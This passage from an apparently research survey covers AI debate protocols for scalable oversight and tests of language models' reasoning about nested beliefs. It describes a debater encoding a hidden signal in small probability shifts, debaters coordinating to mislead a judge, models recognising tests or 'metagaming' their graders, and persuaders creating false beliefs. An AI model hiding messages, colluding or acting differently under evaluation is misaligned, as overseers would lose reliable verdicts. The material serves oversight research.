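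*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. A fast test shows that she is wrong but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers below x into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these subclaims is false. To show which one, Bob would have to factor x, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

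Bob knows that some subclaim is false, but he doesn't know which one. The same is true of Alice, so they couldn't find the flaw by pooling what they know. A standard possible-worlds model can't represent this, because the factors follow logically from x. In such a model, both debaters would know the factors, and Bob would point to the right range.

The judge can't fix this. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong. She splits the argument into ten parts and Bob picks one, and they repeat this twice with the part he picked, which leaves a single step. If Bob can only guess, he reaches the wrong step with probability 1/1,000. The judge therefore sees a correct step 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for a sound argument. A judge who was 50% confident in the argument would be only 50.03% confident after seeing a correct step.

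If the judge rules for Alice whenever the checked step is correct, she wins almost every time with an obfuscated argument. But if the judge accepts Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, Bob can also defeat every sound argument by claiming it has one.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

The prover–estimator protocol gives Bob a different task. Alice is the *prover*, and Bob is the *estimator*, who only has to assign probabilities.

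1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true.
4. A random draw from this distribution marks each subclaim as true or false, and a fixed rule determines what this implies for the original claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
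5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues on that subclaim with the probability Bob gave it.
6. At the last level, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he gives every subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true. A human then judges the one Alice picks. If she says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero, so Bob's ignorance doesn't put him at a disadvantage.

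But if Alice knows which subclaim is false, she can pick it, say that 0.9 is too high, and gain 0.9. So Bob has to know as much as Alice about where the flaw is, but he doesn't have to know more.

The main theorem has two parts. *Soundness* means that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average gain from wrong answers over many questions and needs only limited extra computation. *Completeness* means that an honest Alice has a guaranteed positive expected payoff on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does, provided she can answer every subclaim in her argument and the argument is stable.

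An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A small ρ means a robust argument. Suppose that a conclusion holds if most of 99 published papers support it:

| Argument | Changes needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 papers support it | 17 of the 66 | about 4 |
| 50 of the 99 papers support it | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
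| all 99 subclaims must be true | 1 of the 99 | 99 |

Bob can unfairly defeat an unstable argument by doubting every subclaim a little. If all ten subclaims in the earlier example were true, he could still give each a probability of 0.9 and reject the whole argument, and Alice would gain only 0.1 for being right. The protocol therefore tends to reject unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when the evidence consists of many imprecise human judgments. The protocol is a poor fit for mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof, and they suggest that software could check those parts instead.

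The soundness theorem guarantees that Bob has a good strategy, but it doesn't give him a way to find it. The proof starts with uniform probabilities and corrects them wherever Alice's strategy could distinguish them from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because every correction uses the true answers. The proof only shows that a few corrections are enough, so the resulting strategy isn't too large. The bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The theorem is therefore most useful for arguments that split into only a few subclaims at a time.

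Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. The theorem uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds to it. If Alice commits first and the conditions hold on almost all questions, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium. Here ε is a small error that the designers can choose. The July 2026 revision corrects an earlier version of the theorem, which was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly.

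### Rejecting fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that one. A human judges the last subclaim.

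For example, suppose Alice says 66 of the 99 papers support her conclusion, but most of the 99 don't. Then at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, so Bob has about a 1/4 chance of picking a wrong one. If the argument has three levels like this, a single debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching her, and about 290 debates have a 99% chance. Checking every paper at every level would take 99³ judgments, or almost a million.

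Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not whether any of them is true. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it is a best choice whatever the other does. This is stronger than the prover–estimator result, where Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, and it holds for each question rather than on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgments are the only way to learn about the final subclaims. For the argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden error, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 980 judgments.

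This lower bound assumes that Bob has no knowledge of his own about the subclaims. He could do better with a hunch about where the error is. If he is right that there is an 80% chance the error is among 50 particular steps, picking one of those at random finds it with probability 0.8/50 = 1.6%, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

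*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols in which an efficient judge checks a single AI, so an opponent may not be necessary for some robust computations.

### Debaters who have learned different things

So far the debaters have differed from the judge mainly in how much they can compute. But Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that an AI's advantage over people may come more from facts it has learned about the world than from computing power. Two AI systems may also have learned different facts.

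Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives an exact formula for how much debate gains from differences in what the debaters know. The formula uses the angles between two subspaces, each standing for what one model can represent. If both models were trained on the same data, debate has no advantage over having an AI give feedback directly. Otherwise, the relevant knowledge may belong to only one model, or each may have part of it.

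In the last case, each debater might have read only one of the two files that together show a test score to be worthless, so that conclusion is distributed knowledge. A debater that wins by keeping its file's contents secret has no reason to share them, and Young finds that cooperation breaks down if the incentive to compete is too strong.

Lechner and colleagues study debaters who don't know what convinces the judge. The debaters know a set of possible judging rules and must learn from the verdicts which one the judge uses. They never find out the true answers, so a verdict for the first debater may mean that its answer was right, or only that its opponent missed the argument that would have refuted it. In some of these problems, competing debaters can never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. The competitive incentives that help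 catch lies in the other theorems can therefore hinder learning.

### Judges who can be wrong or misled

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. A theorem that assumes this can't show what happens when people are wrong.

In their own model, a person questions a single AI and sometimes makes mistakes when checking its answers. If the person accepts only claims that pass every check, adding checks leads them to reject more false claims but also more true ones. Suppose each check passes a false claim 75% of the time and a true one 98% of the time. After 16 independent checks, the chance of accepting a false claim is 1%, but the chance of accepting a true one has fallen to 72%.

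A judge's mistakes can also cause debaters to make more mistakes during training. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every constant d > 1, there are problems that debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but where k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the error rate can approach the rate of wrong feedback. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a result by Voudouris and co-authors that dishonest debaters could win if the judge's errors always favour the same kind of answer, though a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

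A debate can do harm even when the verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can usually win in many ways and may choose one that also influences what the judge believes about something else. They measure how much information the debate reveals about a hidden fact unrelated to the question.

In the protocol with random answers, for instance, Alice could report a probability of 0.501 instead of 0.5 to signal "yes" to some unrelated question, and 0.499 to signal "no". For K = 1, the judge tolerates errors of up to 1/600, or about 0.0017, so Bob has no grounds for stopping her. Over a million such steps, she would produce about 501,000 ones for "yes" and 499,000 for "no". Random variation in the count is about 500, so someone who counted the ones could read the signal. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also check for small deviations that persist over many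 steps. This limits the strategy they study but doesn't stop every hidden message.

### Where beliefs about the other debater matter

These theorems differ in how much a debater has to know about its opponent, but none includes an explicit model of nested beliefs.

| Result | What the honest debater has to know about the other |
|---|---|
| Optimal play solves PSPACE problems | nothing |
| Doubly-efficient debate | only what the other has said |
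| Prover–estimator debate | nothing for the prover; for the estimator, what the prover's strategy can distinguish from the truth |
| Rejecting fragile arguments | only the structure of the other's argument |

The estimator comes closest to having an opponent model, since his probabilities have to match what Alice can detect. But the theorem gives him the right strategy for the actual Alice, while a real estimator might have to work out what his opponent knows.

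Suppose that in the example with ten subclaims, Bob could find the false one by doing extra work that lowers his payoff by 0.1. This work prevents a loss of 0.9 if Alice knows which subclaim is false, and is wasted otherwise. He should therefore do it if he believes the probability that she knows is above 1/9. Whether Alice should offer the false argument depends on whether she thinks Bob suspects that she knows where the flaw is, which is a belief of depth three. A model of these nested beliefs could predict when she will offer it. It would also predict that an estimator trained against weaker provers does badly against a prover that knows more than the estimator expects.

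One recent result relies on debaters predicting each other's predictions, although it doesn't represent their beliefs explicitly. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), several debaters know which of two possible answers to a question is true. They choose sides one after another and then present evidence, which the judge treats as if nobody had selected it. Those on the winning side share a reward, and all debaters have a very slight preference for misleading the judge. When evidence for the truth is slightly more convincing, they all give the true answer if their number is even and the false answer if it is odd.

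With three debaters, the larger side wins. If the first two disagree, the third can share the reward with either, so it follows its slight preference for the false answer. The second debater foresees this and backs the false answer too. The first foresees the second's choice and does the same, so the judge hears only the false answer.

This outcome depends on what the debaters believe about each other. Suppose the second debater assigns probability s to the third preferring that the judge be right. If the first debater has given the false answer, the second earns 1/3 by agreeing and s/2 on average by disagreeing, so it tells the truth if s is above 2/3. If the first debater holds the same belief about the third and expects the second to reason this way, it also tells the truth, and the third joins the winning side. All three slightly prefer to mislead the judge, but they tell the truth because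 the first two are wrong about the third.

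## What tests of language models show

A debater that predicts another debater's choice needs a nested belief, which is a belief about what the other debater believes. Whether current language models have nested beliefs involves three questions: whether they answer questions about such beliefs correctly, whether they use them to choose actions, and whether they represent them internally. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a model could answer a question by finding the right sentence in a story, and it could persuade people without working out what they know.

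Most tests consist of questions about characters in a story. For example, "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" has a nesting depth of two. Deciding whether to disclose the flaw has depth three, but one level is the AI's own belief, so the decision depends on a skill that tests measure at depth two.

### Answering questions about nested beliefs

The shortcut for nested questions works if everyone openly saw the same event. Suppose instead that Amy and Ben watch someone put a cake in a cupboard, and then Ben leaves and Amy moves the cake to the fridge. Amy's belief about where the cake is depends on the move, but her belief about Ben's belief depends on the cake being put in the cupboard. You et al. count how many different events settle the successive parts of a question, and call this number its *effective order*. It is two in this story, and would be one if Ben had stayed and openly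 watched the move.

Hi-ToM, an older test, has questions nested up to four levels deep. Researchers found that only 2.5% of the 120 questions at the deepest level had an effective order of four. In 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's actual location. In two other tests, which go only to depth two, 36.2% and 6.6% of the questions had an effective order of two.

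You and colleagues therefore wrote 1,000 questions whose effective order equals their nesting depth, and 800 comparison questions that allow some shortcut. In September 2026 they gave them to GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Twenty people answered a small selection. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the questions without shared events.

| Nesting depth | Models answering directly | Models told to reason step by step | Models with extended thinking | People |
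|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5 | 90.3 | – | 58.3 |
| 2 | 44.6 | 62.0 | – | 31.7 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 49.8 | – | 58.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 39.3 | 60.5 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 21.9 | 34.8 | 57.9 | 11.7 |

The step-by-step column covers only prose stories, while the first column also includes dialogues, but the difference between the columns is still large. Extended thinking, where a model reasons at length before answering, roughly tripled the score at depth four. The steep fall in the first column therefore reflects answering immediately more than the limits of what the models can work out.

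The human scores are a weak baseline. The participants read only three stories and couldn't look back at them while answering, so the test also measured their memory. Shortcuts helped people too, since they correctly answered 41.7% of the comparison questions at depth four.

Scores can also depend on the answer format. Claude Opus 5.5 got 34.0% of the questions right when it had to write its own answer and 92.4% when it chose from seven options. GPT-6 Sol's score rose only slightly, from 55.4% to 58.3%. Options can give a model clues or let it rule out wrong answers, so a high multiple-choice score may be weak evidence that the model could produce the belief unprompted.

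Earlier results looked more impressive, but they came from a test with less nesting than its numbered levels suggest. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, compared models from 2023 and earlier with 29,259 responses from people in the UK. Each person read one of seven short stories and judged one statement about it true or false. GPT-4 got 89% of the statements about mental states right, compared with 90% for people, and at the highest level it got 93%, compared with 82% for people. Street and colleagues number their levels two to six, counting the reader's own belief and every mental-state verb. In an analysis by You and colleagues, the statements had a nesting depth of at most four, and none had an effective order above three. Sometimes the story stated the nested belief outright.

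*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, an older study, compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tasks. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did badly at spotting a faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that it could make the right inference but tended not to commit to a conclusion.

### When a small change breaks the answer

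In one common task, a character sees a closed container whose label is wrong, and a model has to say what she thinks is inside. If the container is transparent, she can see the contents and has no false belief. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made changes of this kind in 2023 and found that models often got the altered tasks wrong. He concluded that the models probably don't have theory of mind.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reply, based on a closer look at the errors, that many of them came from a poor grasp of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. A model trained only on text has no visual experience of transparent bags, for example, so it might be wrong about whether a person can see what is inside one, even if it can correctly infer what she believes from what she sees.

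This is a good defence of the claim that models can represent beliefs, but it doesn't make their predictions more reliable. An AI that misjudges what its overseer can see will also misjudge what the overseer knows, however well it reasons from that mistake.

Street and colleagues answer the worry about shortcuts differently. They argue that a model doesn't have to reason the way people do, as long as its method is general and works across different versions of a task. That seems right, and it makes altered wording a fair test, because a method that fails when the bag is described as transparent isn't general enough.

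### Logic as a source of tests and as a checker

Dynamic epistemic logic can generate new test problems along with their correct answers, so nobody has to work out by hand who believes what. Sileo and Lernould (2023) used it to generate the problems in *MindGames*, which they then translated into English. Within the model families they tested, some with up to 174 billion parameters, larger models didn't consistently do better than chance. GPT-4 did better but still made mistakes.

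The same logic can check the steps a model takes on the way to an answer. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, built a checker for small language models as follows:

1. They generated 20,000 stories and questions, treating each sentence of a story as an event.
2. A program applied the product update after each event and recorded the correct nested beliefs.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote out its reasoning about the same stories, and the program's record showed which of its steps were right.
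4. They trained a second model on these examples to score individual steps.

At test time, a small model writes up to 1,024 chains of reasoning for one question. The checker scores them all, and the answer with the highest total score is used. On Hi-ToM, this raised the average score of Llama3.2-3B from 47.4% to 81.0%, and of Qwen3-4B from 75.1% to 84.5%. Taking the most common answer didn't help, so the gain came from the checker's scores, not just from more attempts.

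These gains may be specific to this kind of story, because Wu and colleagues trained the checker on stories from the Hi-ToM generator. They also chose the best of four ways to combine the step scores, which may have inflated the results. Few of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, so a better score on them isn't strong evidence of better fourth-order reasoning.

You et al. instead split the task between a language model and an ordinary program. The model reads the story once and records who saw each event and who knew that they saw it. The program then answers the questions from these records. It looks up each part of a question separately, because the event that determines what Amy thinks may differ from the one that determines what she thinks Ben thinks. This method scored 70.3% at depth four and 81.0% at depth five without extended thinking, and 83.2% and 85.8%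 with it.

Given correct records for a set of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly. With records written by the models, it got 73.1%. So the remaining errors came from reading the story, not from working through the nesting. Testing a model on its own can therefore underestimate how well it would do with access to such a program, although the model would still have to notice who saw what.

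### Using beliefs to choose actions

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual story task by asking a model to create a belief in a character. For example, one goal was to make Olivia believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it couldn't talk to them. One solution is to bring Olivia into the kitchen while the machine is there, send her away, and then move the machine to the lobby. Other goals concerned what one character believed about another's belief, a nesting depth of two.

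Six models attempted 600 tasks each, and 40 people covered the same tasks between them. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than the people, though its success varied more with the setting, such as a hotel or a military base. For people and the newer models, goals at depth two were about as hard as goals at depth one.

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into questions about a story in which the goal had been achieved. On tasks that involved false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times as high when answering questions as when acting. At that ratio, a model that answered correctly 80% of the time would act successfully only about a third of the time. GPT-5 showed no clear difference between answering and acting.

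All the models and the people were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues call a positive sign for alignment. This difference may only mean that false beliefs take more work to create, because the player has to control what a character doesn't see. The result doesn't show whether a model would choose to deceive anyone.

Unlike the characters in that experiment, the target in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) has private information for the model to discover. A persuader wants the target to choose proposal A out of three. The target initially prefers C and lacks four of the nine relevant facts. Telling it two particular facts makes it choose A, but telling it everything makes it choose B. As in strategic argumentation, the persuader has to know what the target knows to decide what to leave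 out.

In the first experiment, the target was a program that revealed its information and preferences only when asked. OpenAI's o3 played about 200 games in each of two conditions, and 124 people played about as many.

| What the persuader could see | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| the target's knowledge and preferences | 65% | 22% |
| neither, so it had to ask | 6% | 29% |

Revealing facts at random would succeed at most about 10% of the time. When the target's knowledge was hidden, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. It could use a description of the target's mind very well, but it didn't do enough to get one. Moore and colleagues note other possible explanations, such as trouble planning several steps ahead or dealing with a partner that gives so little feedback. o3 dates from April 2025, so newer models may do better.

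The result changed when people, rather than a program, played the target, using preferences assigned by the experimenters. With hidden information, o3 succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%. In a third experiment, where the targets used their own values, o3 again did better than human persuaders. Human targets may volunteer information and respond to rhetoric, which the program did not do. A debater can therefore be very persuasive without working out what its judge knows, so a high win rate is poor evidence that it models its opponent or its judge.

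### Debates in which the judge's beliefs matter

A debater who is told what the judge thinks may choose a side to please her. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They first asked four models for their views several times and in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers, and treated these answers as the models' prior beliefs.

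Each model then chose which side to defend before a judge whose described personality conflicted with the model's prior belief. For example, a model that put duty above retribution faced a judge who favoured vigilante justice. All four models switched sides much more often with such a description than without one (p < 0.0001). The two GPT models switched more often in debates than in *consultancy*, where a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy.

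The models used what they were told about the judge, but the description was false. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned personality and had instructions to be objective. With this judge, debaters won more often when they argued for what they had believed beforehand. Switching sides might still work on a judge who really held the described views. The debaters received the judge's supposed views directly, as in Moore and colleagues' easier condition, so the experiment didn't test whether they could work out a judge's views themselves.

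*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by many of the same researchers, measured the judges' actual beliefs. The experiment had 507 participants across five versions and dealt with unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. In the basic version, a person chose between two claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

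| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The debate group's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028), while the change under consultancy was not. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

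Debate sometimes reinforced what AI judges already believed. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate. With a true general belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. GPT-5.2 also did worse after a debate when it started from a false belief, but Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

The judges in this experiment had real prior beliefs, but the debaters didn't know them. In the 2025 experiment, the debaters had an inaccurate description of the judge. Testing whether debaters exploit a judge's beliefs would require a judge who really holds them and debaters who can learn what they are.

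### Recognising a test

An AI under evaluation can also use information about its situation. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model recognised it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. OpenAI later reported "metagaming" in GPT-5.6 Sol, a related kind of reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

An AI can know that it is being tested without knowing what the evaluator can see, what she has concluded so far, or what she thinks the AI has noticed. The AI in Foxabbott and colleagues' example recognised that it was in a test but misjudged what the human could see.

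A model could also learn to behave differently in tests without having any beliefs about evaluators. If training rewarded careful behaviour on tasks with artificial names and unusually tidy files, the model might become careful whenever it saw these features. A count of how many tests a model recognises would not distinguish this model from one that reasons about what its evaluator knows.

Testers could distinguish an AI that responds to signs of a test from one that responds to what the evaluator knows by keeping those signs the same and changing only what the evaluator has seen. In the flawed report example, they could tell the AI in one version that the overseer has read the log, and in another that she hasn't. If the AI's disclosures differ, it is responding to information about what she knows. To test whether the AI also tracks what she knows about its own knowledge, they could keep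 her knowledge of the flaw fixed and vary whether she knows that the AI noticed it.

### What happens inside the models

Researchers can also look inside a model for information about somebody's beliefs. In one method, called *probing*, they train a simple program to identify a character's belief from the numbers inside a model as it processes a story. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites probing results showing that models can contain representations of beliefs. But a probe can find information that the model never uses.

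You et al. interfered with two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, as they answered questions about a story. The researchers first blocked the models' access to one paragraph of the story at a time. When an answer was correct, hiding the paragraph with the event that settled the full question had the largest effect, making that answer at least 100,000 times less likely on average. Hiding a paragraph that settled only an earlier part of the question had little effect.

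Many wrong answers came from stopping too early. At depth four, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter question, such as what Amy thinks when the question was what Amy thinks Ben thinks. In most of these cases, the answer depended mainly on the paragraph that settled the shorter question, so the models used evidence from the story, but about the wrong person's view.

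In another experiment, You and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at one character's name with the state from a run that used a different character. The information about each character seemed to travel from the name to the place where the model produces its answer without passing through the other names. This gives no sign that the models build up Amy's view and then Ben's view within it, but the researchers say it doesn't rule out such steps.

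These experiments test how models answer questions, so they don't explain why a model that can answer may still fail to act on what it knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives three possible reasons: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted, or its representations of beliefs aren't connected to how it chooses actions. Prompts that tell a model to think about the other player can improve its play, which supports the second explanation. A model may reason about beliefs only when the situation looks like a test of such reasoning.

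*Agentic Large Language Models* proposes testing the third explanation by changing a model's internal representation of another player's beliefs during a game such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. Researchers wouldn't ask the model about beliefs, so any effect would have to appear in its moves. They could adapt the test to oversight by changing an AI's representation of whether the overseer has found the flaw, then checking whether the AI still discloses it.
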